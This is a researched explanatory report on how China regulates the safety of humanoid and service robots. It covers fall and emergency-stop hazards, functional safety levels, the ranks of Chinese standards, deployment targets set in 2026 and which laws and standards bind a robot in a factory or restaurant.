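# How China governs the safety of humanoid and service robots

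## What the robots are, how they can hurt people and how Chinese standards work

Humanoid robots are machines with a roughly human form, meant to do varied tasks in places built for people. China had made over 400 models by July 2026, more than half the world total, according to the government count in Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026). Simpler service robots already deliver meals, clean floors and guide visitors in Chinese hotels, shops and hospitals. The government manages the safety of both largely through technical standards, many of which officials and companies are still writing while the robots are in use. To understand the rules, it helps to know how the machines fail. For example, the usual last resort in a factory is a red button that cuts the power, but this can make a walking robot more dangerous.

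### Humanoid robots, service robots and embodied AI

*Robotics — Vocabulary* (2021), the International Organization for Standardization (ISO)'s standard reference for robot terms, defines a humanoid as a "robot with body, head and limbs, looking and moving like a human". A draft revision (2025) adds that "moving" covers both travelling on the lower limbs and handling things with the upper ones. According to Xinhua, an August 2026 draft guideline from China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) instead defines a humanoid as an AI-driven terminal with human-like form and capabilities that can do complex tasks autonomously. A torso with two arms on a wheeled base fits the MIIT definition better than ISO's.

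*A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards* (Prather and Keller, 2025), a report by a study group at the engineering association IEEE, has a chapter that gives up on defining humanoids. Precise lists of features left out too many robots, while loose ones didn't leave out any. The chapter recommends sorting robots by structure, capability and use instead. In practice, typical humanoids are still easy to recognize. One example is Digit, a two-legged machine from the American company Agility Robotics that carries plastic totes around warehouses.

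A service robot, such as a wheeled cabinet that takes the lift to deliver a meal to a hotel room, does useful work for people outside industrial automation. The category depends on the job, so a humanoid is an industrial robot when it feeds parts to an assembly line and a service robot when it greets customers in a showroom. Different safety standards can apply to the same machine in each job.

Embodied AI, or "embodied intelligence" in Chinese documents, is AI that perceives and acts through a physical body. For example, a robot might use camera images to work out how to unpack a bag of groceries it has never seen before. In *Embodied AI*, Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025) place it at the intersection of classical robotics and AI agents, and concede that the term is partly marketing. A delivery cart may use much more embodied AI than a humanoid that only replays recorded motions.

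### How a robot can injure someone

The most obvious hazard is impact, when an arm swings into someone's face or the whole robot walks into them. A robot can also crush a finger in a closing joint or pin a person against a wall. Unexpected movement makes both hazards worse, because people put their hands near a machine they believe is at rest. A software fault, a bad sensor reading or a misunderstood instruction can cause such movement. A lithium-ion battery can also overheat and burn if someone overcharges it or a fall crushes it, and cutting power to the motors does not remove the energy stored in its cells.

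Legged robots can also hurt people by falling, the hazard that sets them apart from other robots. Using a database of more than 160 models, Prather and Keller put the average humanoid at 163 cm and 66 kg, and nearly all have shells of metal, carbon fibre or hard plastic. They warn that such a machine could trap a toddler, a pet or an elderly person underneath it. By a rough calculation, a rigid body of that size tipping over about its feet would release about 530 joules (its weight times the height of its midpoint), and its head would hit the floor at about 7 metres per second, or 25 km/h. Real robots tend to fold at the knees and land more slowly, but the blow is still heavy.

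Keeping people at a distance would deal with most of these dangers. Warehouse carts do this by slowing down or stopping when someone comes close. The method is less useful for humanoids. Melonee Wise, who worked on Digit at Agility, pointed out in Tech Briefs' *Safety in Motion* that a humanoid's value lies in going out and touching things.

### Why an emergency stop can make a humanoid fall

Machine builders distinguish three ways of stopping a machine, which *Functional safety of machine controls* (Hauke, Schaefer and colleagues, 2019) describes for German industry. A category 0 stop cuts power to the motors immediately. A category 1 stop uses the motors to brake the machine to a standstill, then cuts their power. A category 2 stop also uses the motors to brake the machine, but keeps them powered to hold it still.

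For an arm bolted to the floor, category 0 is usually enough. The motors go dead, brakes clamp the joints, and the floor carries the load. The arm freezes where it is. With a two-legged robot the same button starts a different sequence:

1. Before the stop, the robot is upright only because its motors keep correcting its posture, so that its weight stays over the area its feet enclose or comes back over it with the next step.
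2. Someone presses the button and the motors lose their torque. The corrections end.
3. If the joints have no brakes, the knees and hips give way and the robot slumps.
4. If they do have brakes, the robot turns into a rigid statue on two small feet. In mid-stride its weight is already moving forward, and it topples.
5. It lands on whatever is beside it, which may be the person who came close enough to press the button.

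Prather and Keller conclude that a humanoid with every joint braked and powered off is not necessarily in a safe state. *Beyond the Collision*, a trade article in Machine Design, adds that the resulting fall may be more dangerous than whatever prompted the stop.

The IEEE group's report outlines five levels of behaviour for a robot's stop button. Level 0 cuts the power and level 1 applies brakes. At level 2 the robot curls up where it is to make itself smaller. At level 3 it looks at its surroundings and moves to a safe position, and a variant keeps enough reserve power to do so after the main supply fails. A level 4 robot always moves so that a sudden collapse would miss anyone nearby. The higher levels need working sensors, computers and motors, but a fault in one of those may be the reason someone pressed the button. They are also hard to reconcile with a common requirement in existing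 safety standards that a stop must introduce no new hazards, because a robot that steps sideways to keep its balance may step into somebody.

A robot needs room to stop even when its emergency stop works. Rainbow Robotics' *Emergency Stop Procedures*, a manual for its legged RBQ robot, tells users to allow up to about a metre on flat ground and more on slopes.

A broad wheeled base that stays upright without power removes much of the difficulty, though a robot on such a base can still tip when it reaches too far with a heavy load. Balance therefore matters more than human shape, and ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots* likewise covers any machine that needs active control to stay balanced, with or without legs. It was still a committee draft in June 2026, and it applies only to workplaces that exclude or restrict the public.

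### Risk assessment, functional safety and performance levels

Engineers use a risk assessment to decide how much protection a machine needs. Hauke and colleagues describe the usual order. The designer first defines the machine's limits, meaning who will use it, where and for what, including reasonably foreseeable misuse. The designer then lists the hazards in every phase of the machine's life, including cleaning and repair, estimates how severe and how likely the harm from each one is, and judges whether the risk is acceptable. If it is not, the first remedy is to design the hazard out, for instance with a lighter arm. Guards and protective devices come second, and warnings in the manual come last.

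Some protection, such as padding on an elbow, works without electronics. Functional safety is the part that depends on a control system working correctly when needed. For example, a robot may slow down when a scanner detects a person. This response is a safety function, and it is only as reliable as the sensor, computer and motor control that carry it out. Performance levels grade that reliability from a (lowest) to e (highest).

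The level a function must reach depends on whether the injury would be irreversible, whether people are exposed often (more than once every 15 minutes) or for long periods, and whether they could get out of the way. The blade of a paper-cutting guillotine requires level e because the injury would be irreversible, exposure is frequent or long, and people can hardly ever avoid it. A humanoid that might fall on the people working beside it all day also meets the first two conditions. It would require level d if the person at risk is an alert adult who may be able to step back, but a patient in bed cannot, which points to level e.

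Level d means that the safety function fails dangerously with a probability between one in ten million and one in a million per hour. Prather and Keller note that ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, requires this level for typical high-risk functions. At the higher rate, one robot running day and night would have such a failure about once in 114 years, and a fleet of 10,000 running at once would have one about every 100 hours. During a dangerous failure the protection is missing, but someone gets hurt only if they need it at that moment.

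Measuring failures per hour suits parts that wear out or break at known rates. It suits balance poorly, because a robot can fall on a wet floor even when every component is working. Prather and Keller therefore argue that success rates in defined situations are a better measure. Writing in September 2025, they found no standard test for validating a balance safety function. They point to the car industry, which already analyses cases where an automated system works as designed but the design is not good enough for the road.

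### Why learned control is harder to verify

If a factory arm moves between twelve programmed points, an engineer can read the program, run the cycle and expect the same path tomorrow. In a robot with learned control, the behaviour comes from a neural network trained on demonstrations or in simulation. The network is a huge table of numbers that nobody can read as a list of rules. Its inputs are camera images, which never repeat exactly, so testers can only check a sample of the situations the robot could face. Training in simulation adds what Perlo and colleagues call the "reality gap", where a model that did well in a simulated room behaves differently in a real one.

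Sampling requires a great deal of testing at the reliability that level d demands. To show by trial alone, with 95% confidence, that dangerous failures occur less than once in a million hours, a maker needs about three million hours of running without a dangerous failure. That is 1,000 robots operating non-stop for 125 days. For ordinary control circuits, engineers avoid this by calculating reliability from the known failure rates of the parts, but a neural network has no parts with known failure rates. A software update may also invalidate the test results. If the network keeps learning in use, the robot will differ somewhat from the one the laboratory tested.

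Safety also depends on context that a rule about speed or force does not capture. *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer*, from the University of Pennsylvania's GRASP Lab, gives the example of pouring hot water, which is fine into a mug but not onto a hand, though the arm movement may be almost identical.

Engineers can partly work around this by leaving the learned controller unchanged and adding a conventional limiter that caps speed or force regardless of the network's output. This works better for arms than for legs, because a limiter meant to prevent falls will cause one if it blocks a recovery step at the wrong moment.

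### The ranks of Chinese standards

The National People's Congress's *Standardization Law of the People's Republic of China* (2017), in force since 1 January 2018, sorts standards by who issues them. Only national standards can be mandatory.

| Rank | Usual prefix | Who issues it | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory national standard | GB | The State Council (China's cabinet) or a body it authorises | No one may make, sell or import a product that fails it |
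| Recommended national standard | GB/T | The national standardisation authority | Voluntary unless a law, contract or tender requires it |
| Industry standard | Letters for the sector, such as JB/T for machinery | A ministry, where no recommended national standard exists | Voluntary on the same terms |
| Local standard | DB | A provincial authority, or a city authority with its approval | Voluntary on the same terms, within that area |
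| Association standard (also "group" or "community" standard) | T/ | An industry association or alliance | For members by agreement, and for anyone else who adopts it |
| Enterprise standard | Q/ | A company | For the company that announces it |

The law reserves mandatory standards for matters such as health, the safety of life and property, and national security. No lower-ranking standard may set weaker requirements than a mandatory one.

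"Voluntary" standards bind companies more in China than the English word suggests. Companies must announce which standards they follow, and their products must then meet them. A company whose product falls short of a standard it has announced bears civil liability, even if the standard is only a recommended one. If the product fails a mandatory standard, the company also faces penalties under the product quality and consumer protection laws, and criminal liability in serious cases. China is still developing its national standards for humanoids. The first six take effect on 1 April 2027, and nine mandatory ones were still only proposed projects in December 2026.

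Standards, tests, certificates and laws are different things, though people often use the words interchangeably. Suppose a mandatory standard required a humanoid to stay upright for ten seconds after an emergency stop. To test this, a laboratory would press the stop button on a sample robot and time it, which would give a result for that robot on that floor. A certificate would be a certification body's statement that the model meets the standard, sometimes issued after a factory inspection as well. The law would make it illegal to sell a robot that falls after five seconds. The law can also require a certificate before sale, as China Compulsory Certification (CCC) does for listed types of product.

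### Who does what in government

Four bodies appear throughout the Chinese rules:

- MIIT promotes the robot industry and drafts many of its standards, since December 2025 with a technical committee for humanoids and embodied AI.
- The State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR) approves national standards and oversees product quality, certification and recalls.
- The Ministry of Science and Technology funds research programmes and sets rules for the ethical review of research.
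- The Cyberspace Administration regulates online services, data and personal information, including AI services offered to the public.

MIIT therefore drafts safety requirements for an industry it is also responsible for growing. The National People's Congress partly separated drafting from approval for mandatory national standards. A ministry can propose and draft one, but the standardisation authority, which belongs to SAMR, decides whether the project goes ahead, and the State Council or a body it authorises gives final approval. Recommended national standards do not need the State Council's approval, and for an industry standard the ministry only has to file a copy with the standardisation authority.

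## Promoting the industry: national plans, deployment targets and their effect on safety

MIIT set out its plans for humanoids in 2023, about two years before it had a committee to write standards for them. The government has since set dates and numerical targets for production and use, but most of its safety requests have included neither. Officials wanted humanoids in regular use by the end of 2026, three months before the first six national standards for them take effect.

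### From the 2023 guiding opinions to the five-year plan

MIIT's *人形机器人创新发展指导意见* (2023), or guiding opinions on the innovative development of humanoid robots, predicted that humanoids would become the next disruptive product after computers, smartphones and new-energy vehicles. By 2025, MIIT wanted batch production, two or three globally influential companies and two or three industrial clusters. By 2027, it wanted production at scale and for humanoids to be an important new engine of economic growth. The industry met the first production goal. *Embodied AI: China's ambitious path to transform its robotics industry* (2026), a report by the German research institute MERICS, puts China's 2025 output at 12,800 humanoids, about 90% of the world total.

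The document covers safety in the sixth of its seven parts. MIIT asked for better functional safety, stronger network security, and risk assessments of whole robots, key components, core software and algorithms. It also wanted test methods with indicators for safety and reliability, laboratories able to apply them, and ethical standards. These are sensible subjects, and MIIT named them early, but it set no thresholds or deadlines for any of them. On safety, the headline goals for 2025 include only a promise to explore "effective governance mechanisms". The Chinese word *anquan*, which means both safety and security, also appears in those goals, but there it refers to a secure supply of components.

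Embodied AI then entered the documents that set priorities for the whole government. According to China Electronics News (2026), it first appeared in the premier's annual government work report in 2025, as a future industry to cultivate. The 2026 report repeated the commitment, and the outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan, for 2026 to 2030, aims to make embodied AI a new source of economic growth. *出口商品技术指南* (MOFCOM, 2026), the Ministry of Commerce's export guide for robot makers, quotes a passage from the same plan that calls for faster development and regional clusters in robotics and other strategic industries. These passages are too short to contain technical rules, but they matter for safety because provinces and state companies take their priorities from them, and the passages emphasize growth.

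### The June 2026 deployment programme

In June 2026 MIIT and the State-owned Assets Supervision and Administration Commission (SASAC), which oversees companies owned by the central government, launched a programme of "real-scene training" aimed at workplaces that might use the robots. According to Xinhua's *实景实训行动启动 人形机器人加速开启“作业模式”* (2026), the two bodies want humanoids and similar robots to pass validation and enter regular deployment in a first group of settings by the end of 2026. They also want more than 100 high-value uses and the capacity to deploy robots at the 10,000-unit scale.

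Caixin's *China Targets 10,000 Humanoid Robots in Commercial Use by End-2026* (2026) reported the last goal as more than 10,000 humanoids in commercial use. That target is much harder to meet, because an industry could have the capacity to deploy 10,000 robots while far fewer were at work.

MIIT explained its reasons in China Electronics News' *实景实训推动人形机器人从“能用”跨越到“好用”* (2026). The robots' AI models and hardware still had weaknesses, and developers had too little data from real machines. Officials wanted humanoids to move from "kung fu mode", a reference to the martial-arts shows that made them famous, to "work mode".

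China Policy's *real-world training drive targets mass robot deployment* is the fullest English account of the training drive. Ten provinces and cities, including Beijing, Shanghai and Guangdong, must each select at least 20 training spaces, and the state companies must add at least ten each. For each space, the organisation that will use the robot forms a consortium with a robot maker or service provider. They adapt the workplace, agree on the limits of the task and train the robot there. The user or an outside body then tests the robot's success rate, efficiency, safety, reliability and cost. Under the principle "validate one, deploy a batch, drive a wider field", the province or state company copies systems that pass to similar sites.

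The programme therefore puts a safety check before the wider roll-out. It also calls for collision detection, force limits, emergency braking and black boxes that record a robot's actions. Other measures include lifelong identity records, risk warnings, ways to withdraw a failing application and local trials of robot insurance. China Policy's account gives no threshold for any of these. Emergency braking especially needs one, because a robot could fall when it brakes.

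Beijing Municipal Government's *人形机器人与具身智能实景实训工作计划表（模板）*, the template for participants' work plans, shows what officials asked to see in writing. Its model entry is a humanoid that plugs test connectors into battery packs at several hundred volts, a job that exposes human workers to electric arcs. The robot must:

- recognise the parts correctly at least 98% of the time
- place the connector to within half a millimetre
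- finish each cycle in 15 seconds
- succeed at least 99% of the time.

The target is ten robots by November 2026. The form has columns for the user, the task, the technical requirements, the consortium members and the number of robots deployed, but none for safety. A company could include safety requirements in the technical requirements column, though the example entry has none.

Moving workers away from electric arcs makes them safer. But at one cycle every 15 seconds, a robot with a 99% success rate fails more than twice an hour. Most of those failures would only cause delays, but an occasional one might damage a live connector, and someone would then have to approach the robot to fix the problem. A safety column could include the procedure for doing this.

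The timetable was also short. Xinhua reported the programme on 9 June, with work plans due on 30 June and final reports on 30 November. Participants then had five months to adapt a workplace, train and test a robot, and report. MIIT and SASAC promised to favour strong performers in later policies, standards and projects, which gives a province a reason to report success. The user who tests the robot may also belong to the consortium that wants to deploy it.

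### What the industry figures count

Official statistics cover robotics as a whole much better than they cover humanoids. The revenue figures below come from Xinhua's *China releases ethical guidelines for intelligent robot research, development* (2026) and cover companies above a certain size across the robotics industry. The export figure comes from the Ministry of Commerce guide.

| Figure | Date | What it covers |
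|---|---|---|
| Over 140 makers and 330 models | End of 2025 | Humanoids in China |
| 12,800 robots made | 2025 | Humanoids in China |
| More than 400 models | 20 July 2026 | Humanoids in China |
| Revenue above 300 billion yuan ($44.7 billion) | 2025 | Larger companies in all of robotics |
| Revenue of 165.5 billion yuan, up 24.5% on a year earlier | First half of 2026 | Larger companies in all of robotics |
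| Exports of $1.742 billion, up 52% | 2025 | Robots with their own customs codes |

Three categories of industrial robot made up 72.4% of the 2025 exports. Until 1 January 2026, China had no customs code for "intelligent bionic robots", which presumably include humanoids, and no separate codes for cleaning robots. The 2025 total shows that Chinese robots sell well abroad, but it gives almost no information about humanoids or household robots.

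Humanoids are still a small part of the industry. China made about 43 industrial robots for every humanoid in 2025. Humanoid production has risen quickly since. Shanghai Municipal Government's *Humanoid robots to see 'large-scale deployment'* (2026) reports that one company, Agibot, reached 15,000 humanoids in June 2026, more than the whole country made in 2025. Manufacturing capacity is therefore not the obstacle to China having 10,000 working robots.

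It is much less certain how many of these machines do productive work. MERICS lists training centres, research laboratories, logistics and manufacturing as the main destinations in 2025, but gives no figures for these or for shows and rental. Descriptions of individual sites suggest the productive share was small. Most humanoids were in small trials at single points in a process, usually doing auxiliary tasks, and the founder of the leading maker UBTech called factory humanoids "only half as efficient as humans". The best results in logistics are higher. Caixin reports that some robots from the start-up Robotera, working with China Post and the courier SF Express, reached 85% of human efficiency.

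MERICS cites a securities firm's estimate that a humanoid becomes worth buying at 160,000 yuan, the cost of employing a worker for two years at 80,000 yuan a year. The average price was between 300,000 and 500,000 yuan. A robot that produced half as much as a worker over the same hours would save only 40,000 yuan a year, so its price would have to fall to 80,000 yuan, although a robot that also worked a night shift could justify a higher price. By June 2026, China Daily's *Humanoid robots enter mass market* (2026) reported sharp price falls. Three months later, Li (2026), in *China's humanoid robot race, Part 1*, found that mass production still exceeded proven demand. Executives quoted in *China's humanoid robots aren't smart enough to take your job* (2026) said the robots struggled whenever a task departed from its programmed routine.

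Safety depends more on how many hours robots spend near people than on how many robots are made. Research robots are used mostly around trained staff, and stage robots are near a crowd for a few minutes, but a parcel-sorting robot may work beside the same people all day. If the June programme succeeds, people's exposure to robots could therefore rise much faster than production.

### The planning agency's warnings

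The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's economic planning agency, has been less enthusiastic than MIIT about the pace. On 27 November 2025 its spokeswoman, Li Chao, warned that very similar robots from more than 150 companies could flood the market and squeeze out research and development, according to Fortune's *China warns of bubble risks in booming humanoid robots arena* (2025). The year-end figure is slightly lower, at 140 makers, probably because the two counts define a maker differently. More than half the companies were start-ups or had come from other industries, which Li called good for innovation, according to eNCA's *China says humanoid robot buzz carries bubble risk*. She also said the technology, its commercialisation and its uses were not yet mature.

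The warning did not slow the industry much. MIIT set up its standards committee the following month, and MERICS thought this might reduce the number of competitors, but the number of models grew from about 330 to more than 400 by July. On 1 June 2026 regulators approved a 4.2 billion yuan share offering by Unitree, one of the best-known makers. The deployment programme, launched days later, gave makers a new source of customers by requiring state companies to open their workplaces to robots.

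Li Chao repeated the warning on 28 August 2026, cautioning against blind imitation and a herd-like rush, according to Global Times' *China requires robotics industry development to suit local conditions* (2026). In the same remarks, she promised a national system for collecting data from real robots, more training scenarios and help for companies developing the AI models. The NDRC evidently wants to direct the boom better rather than end it.

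By then the hardware was becoming even more alike, and Yicai Global's *Falling Costs, Converging Hardware Push Humanoid Robot Race Toward AI* (2026) found that makers were now competing mainly on the models that control the robots. The duplication had also spread to robot training grounds. CAICT's *具身智能训练场研究报告* (2026), a study by a government research academy and two partners, described sites that repeated each other's tasks, produced limited data and had no sustainable business model.

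Overcapacity could make robots less safe by driving a price war, which leaves makers less money for brakes on every joint, duplicate sensors and months of testing. A buyer watching a demonstration cannot easily tell whether these are missing. MERICS describes such a price war and says that work on capabilities is far ahead of safety research, though it gives no example of a maker cutting safety to save money. Start-ups that fail would also leave owners with robots that nobody updates, repairs or recalls. However, when makers' robots have similar hardware, it is easier to write one test that works for many models.

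### The governance-lag argument

Shaoshan Liu, who directs embodied AI at a research institute in Shenzhen, has given the fullest statement of the idea that promotion outruns regulation. *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* (Liu, 2026) defines governance lag as the delay between a measurable change in how robots are deployed and a response by institutions able to deal with the consequences. The definition also includes any mismatch between what the institutions can do and what the change requires.

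Liu divides the lag into three parts. Observational lag is the time before anyone can reliably see where robots work and what tasks they have taken over. Institutional lag is the time agencies then need to act, which is long because their powers cover particular jobs, companies or products. Distributive lag is the time before help reaches the workers and regions that lose out. Each delay tends to worsen the next, although people can lose out even when the government is watching closely.

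The general problem is old. Scholars have long described a "pacing problem", in which law changes more slowly than technology. The Collingridge dilemma adds that a technology is easiest to shape before anyone knows its effects, and hardest once they are plain. Liu gives three reasons why robots with general AI models make this worse:

- An improvement to a shared model can spread through software updates to robots in many industries at once.
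- Robots take over tasks within a job before they eliminate the job, so employment statistics miss the change.
- The company that controls the model may be far from the workplace where the harm occurs.

The first and last of these directly affect physical safety. For example, a faulty update from an outside developer could reach robots in a warehouse and a hospital on the same night.

But most of the paper is about jobs, income and market power. Liu treats physical danger as one of several harms that grow when governments respond late, and provides no evidence that Chinese robots injure people more often than others. He also concedes that some regulation already exists, that most of these robots are still in research, pilots or early sales, and that there is little direct data on their deployment. His argument is stronger evidence that governments lack information than that they have allowed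 dangerous products.

Liu proposes a useful test, under which a lag ends only when a government changes an enforceable obligation, opens a formal review, activates a funded programme of adjustment or delivers material support. Public statements and preliminary consultations do not count. The NDRC's warnings and the nine proposed mandatory standards fail this test, as does MIIT's August 2026 draft guideline, which proposes at least 100 key standards by 2028. The six standards due in April 2027 pass only partly, because they are voluntary by default.

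### Trials and early standards as a safety policy

A good reply to Liu's argument is that regulators cannot write sound rules for robots they have never seen at work. Supervised trials let them learn while the fleet is small, which is when the Collingridge dilemma suggests a technology is easiest to change. China also began writing standards before humanoids were common. MIIT's committee published a standards framework for humanoids in February 2026, and one of its six parts covers safety and ethics.

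In July 2026 Ke Jixin, a vice-minister at MIIT, said that the move to batch deliveries placed greater demands on safety governance and that standards must be put into practice (Ma, 2026, *Nation sets standards to propel humanoid robot industry toward mass production*). An official from the committee's secretariat told Yang (2026), a reporter at China Electronics News, that the committee's planned safety standards would cover robots from development and training through use and repair to retirement.

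Trials can also supply evidence that a laboratory can't. Verifying a learned controller by trial alone can take three million hours of operation, which a fleet of 10,000 robots working continuously would log in less than two weeks. The robots would need to have the same hardware and software and do comparable tasks, and someone would have to record every dangerous failure. The black boxes in the June programme would help record these failures. But during the trial, the people working beside the robots would be exposed to the risk it was meant to measure.

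Early standards are only partly a safety measure. Zhang (2026), a researcher at the University of Technology Sydney, describes them as an "industrial accelerator" because common interfaces and tests let a fragmented industry grow faster. She also argues that safety requirements should control which robots can be sold. A standard for a plug or a data format helps the industry grow but doesn't keep unsafe robots off the market, so a count of 100 standards is a poor measure of how much safety regulation China has.

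China's promotion of humanoid robots is ahead of its regulation, judged by dates and enforceable duties, since regular deployment was due before the first national humanoid standards take effect. But officials have included safety in their plans since 2023, and general product law already applies to the robots.

The June programme could close part of the gap with little extra work. Its work-plan template already records who uses a robot, for what task and with which partners, which is much of what Liu wants companies to report. The template would also need to record the software version, operating hours, effects on workers and safety incidents. MIIT would have to collect this information regularly, since a single report in November cannot show how a robot behaves after a year of updates. The validation step needs a tester who has no stake in the deployment and has the power to stop it. Otherwise,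 a consortium under pressure to meet its November target can approve its own robot, and the province can then repeat the deployment at other sites.

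## Working out which safety rules bind a robot in China

A factory that joins the June 2026 deployment programme needs to know which safety rules apply to its robot before it can agree on the limits of the task. China has no national law specifically for robots. The duties of makers and users come from general laws and from standards of several ranks, some of which predate the current generation of humanoids. As of early December 2026, no mandatory national standard written for humanoids was in force.

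### The search, step by step

1. Describe the use. Note what the robot will do, where it will work and who will come within its reach. The job decides the category, so a humanoid that moves from an assembly line to a showroom needs a new search.
2. List the general laws. They apply even when nobody has written a standard for the machine.
3. Look for mandatory national standards, whose numbers begin with GB alone. Check the parts as well as the whole robot, because a component such as a charger may have its own.
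4. Look for recommended national standards (GB/T) and industry standards. Then check whether a law, a tender, a contract or the company's own public announcement makes any of them binding.

The Product Quality Law of 1993 matters most in step 2. It requires a product that could endanger people to meet the national and industry standards that protect health and safety. Where no such standard exists, the product must still meet the general requirement to protect people and property, so even the maker of a new kind of robot has safety duties. The wording dates from a time when industry standards could also be mandatory. Since 2018 only national standards can be, so it is somewhat unclear how far the law makes voluntary safety standards binding.

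Other laws bind the organisation that uses the robot. Under the Work Safety Law, an employer that brings in new equipment must learn its safety characteristics, take protective measures and train the staff. The consumer protection law requires restaurants, hotels and shops to keep their customers safe. The Personal Information Protection Law applies if the robot's cameras or microphones collect data about identifiable people. A separate body of law determines who pays after an injury.

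In steps 3 and 4, the letter in a project's number is a better guide to its legal status than a "GB" label. SESEC's *China’s First Standards System for Humanoid Robots and Embodied Intelligence*, from a European project that follows Chinese standardisation, lists nine numbered national projects on embodied AI and marks eight of them "GB", so they could be mistaken for mandatory standards. All nine numbers contain a Z, which stands for a guidance document. A mandatory project has a Q in that position and a recommended one has a T. The authorities have cancelled one of the nine, on grading the intelligence of robots.

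A standard can also take effect months after its approval. SAMR approved the first six national humanoid standards in October 2026, but they take effect on 1 April 2027. A buyer can ask for compliance with them in a contract before then.

### The older robot standards

Three earlier standards cover most of the ground that a search will turn up today.

| Standard | Subject | ISO edition it follows | Legal force |
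|---|---|---|---|
| GB 11291.1-2011 | Industrial robots | ISO 10218-1:2006 | Issued as mandatory; accounts of its current status conflict |
| GB/T 36530-2018 | Personal care robots | ISO 13482:2014 | Recommended |
| GB/T 38244-2019 | General principles of robot safety | No single ISO counterpart | Recommended |

The current entry for GB 11291.1 in the national standards database, together with any conversion notice, shows whether the standard is still mandatory. A printed copy can be out of date, because in 2017 the standardisation authority turned more than 1,000 mandatory standards into recommended ones by changing the prefix but not the number or text, and old copies still carry the letters GB. A maker who has not checked should treat the standard as mandatory, because complying unnecessarily would only mean some extra testing, while ignoring a mandatory standard could make the robot illegal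 to sell. Even if the standard is only recommended, a court or a buyer may well judge the robot against it.

The Chinese text is also based on the 2006 ISO edition, which ISO replaced in 2011 and again in 2025, so a robot can comply with it and still fall short of current international practice. Its definition of an industrial robot is broad enough to include a mobile machine with arms, so it can cover a humanoid on a production line. However, the requirements were originally developed for arms on fixed bases, which do not fall over when they lose power, as a humanoid can.

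GB/T 36530 is better suited to robots that work close to the public. It covers mobile servant robots, machines that assist a person's movements and machines that carry people. Physical contact is a normal part of their work, and loss of stability is one of the hazards the maker has to consider. The standard doesn't cover medical or industrial robots. GB/T 38244 sets out principles for robots in general and is most useful when neither specialised standard fits.

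### A humanoid in an appliance factory

Suppose a washing-machine factory buys a two-legged humanoid to move metal panels from a rack to an assembly line. Workers walk past within reach of its arms. This is industrial work, so the robot counts as an industrial robot despite its shape.

The Product Quality Law binds the maker, and the Work Safety Law binds the factory. Next, the factory should treat GB 11291.1 as mandatory until someone has confirmed its status. It should also check the status of the companion standard, GB 11291.2-2013, which follows ISO 10218-2:2011 and covers the complete installation, including the gripper and the layout of the work area.

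A search for humanoid standards turns up more results, but they are less binding. In June 2026 MIIT proposed an industry standard for humanoids in appliance manufacturing because several appliance companies were already using the robots. It would set performance indicators for the robots and describe how to assess them. The indicators would help a factory compare suppliers, but they would not set limits on how far a robot may fall or how close a worker may stand. The same batch included proposals on after-sales service and on humanoids in electrical substations, where wheeled robots cannot reach about 30% of the inspection points.

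On 16 November 2026 MIIT also issued five humanoid standards that its committee manages. According to CNFOL's *工信部发布5项人形机器人标准* (2026), they cover intelligence evaluation, key components and training. Physical safety is not among the three subjects.

The factory therefore has to fill the largest gap through its own risk assessment and its contract with the supplier. For example, it could require the robot to meet the motion-control part of the GB/T 48317 series, the main group among the six standards due in April 2027. It could also specify what the robot must do when someone presses the stop button. The contract would then oblige the supplier to meet both requirements, although neither is a legal condition for selling the robot to anyone else.

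### A delivery robot in a restaurant

A wheeled robot that carries dishes to tables in a restaurant is a service robot. The Product Quality Law binds its maker. The restaurant owes a duty of safety to its customers under the consumer protection law and to its waiters under the Work Safety Law. If the robot's navigation cameras film diners, the restaurant also has to consider whether it is collecting personal information.

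GB 11291.1 does not apply to restaurant delivery robots, because serving food is not industrial automation. China also has no mandatory national standard written specifically for these robots, but mandatory standards on other subjects can still apply. For example, a tray that touches food directly must meet the food-contact rules.

Among the recommended standards, GB/T 36530 is the closest match for a robot that carries plates, though such a robot fits only loosely into the standard's "personal care" category. GB/T 38244 can cover what GB/T 36530 leaves out. A restaurant chain can make either standard binding by naming it in a tender. Cities may add rules about where robots can operate.

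The new rules would not cover the restaurant robot, a cabinet on wheels, because both the standards due in April 2027 and the nine proposed mandatory ones are for humanoids. If the maker adds a head and two arms to clear tables, the robot may count as a humanoid under MIIT's definition, and different rules would then apply. Service robots without a human shape are far more common in restaurants, and for physical safety they would still depend on standards from 2018 and 2019.

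### The 2026 standard system and the draft guide

China had humanoid standards under way before it had a plan for how they fitted together. MIIT's committee released that plan, the Standards System for Humanoid Robots and Embodied Intelligence, on 28 February 2026. More than 120 research institutes, companies and industrial users took part, according to SESEC. The system has six parts:

- foundational and common standards, such as terminology
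- "brain-inspired intelligence" and computing, which covers data and the training and running of AI models
- limbs and components
- complete robots and their integration
- applications, including operation and maintenance in particular settings
- safety and ethics, which apply throughout a robot's life.

A company can use the system to find relevant standards and see which are planned, but the system creates no duties of its own. How binding each standard is depends on its rank. The committee published an initial list of 52 standards with the system, along with two initiatives, one on identity management for humanoids and one on safe development.

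When MIIT first proposed the committee, it outlined a five-part system with a separate part for safety. The final version combines safety with ethics and gives AI its own part. Separating AI makes sense for robots with learned control, but it splits the expertise on a hazard such as a bad balance decision between two groups. The AI group would know how the controller was trained, while the injuries a 66 kg robot can cause by falling on someone would be the safety group's subject.

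In August 2026 MIIT published a draft guide for a national version of the system. It keeps the same six areas and adds a target of at least 100 key standards by 2028, with more than 200 companies promoting and applying them. Under MIIT's plan, the most urgently needed standards come first, and the system changes as the technology does.

Xinhua reported that more than 100 humanoid standards were already in development or preliminary research in China and abroad, so the target is less demanding than it sounds. Finishing them would still take a lot of work, but the draft does not set aside any number of standards for physical safety.

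Public comment on the guide closed on 23 September 2026. The August text is a consultation draft, not settled policy. Even a final version would only be a plan for standards, so a robot maker could not violate it as it could a mandatory standard.

### Who writes the rules

MIIT published a list of 65 proposed committee members in November 2025, according to TechNode's *China unveils humanoid robot standards committee* (2025). SESEC's later *List of Members of the First Standardization Technical Committee on Humanoid Robots* has 76. Xie Shaofeng of MIIT chairs the committee. The five deputy chairmen include Wang Xingxing, the founder of Unitree, and Peng Zhihui, a co-founder of AgiBot. Two others lead the humanoid innovation centres in Shanghai and Beijing, which also build robots. The fifth comes from the Chinese Institute of Electronics, which runs the secretariat.

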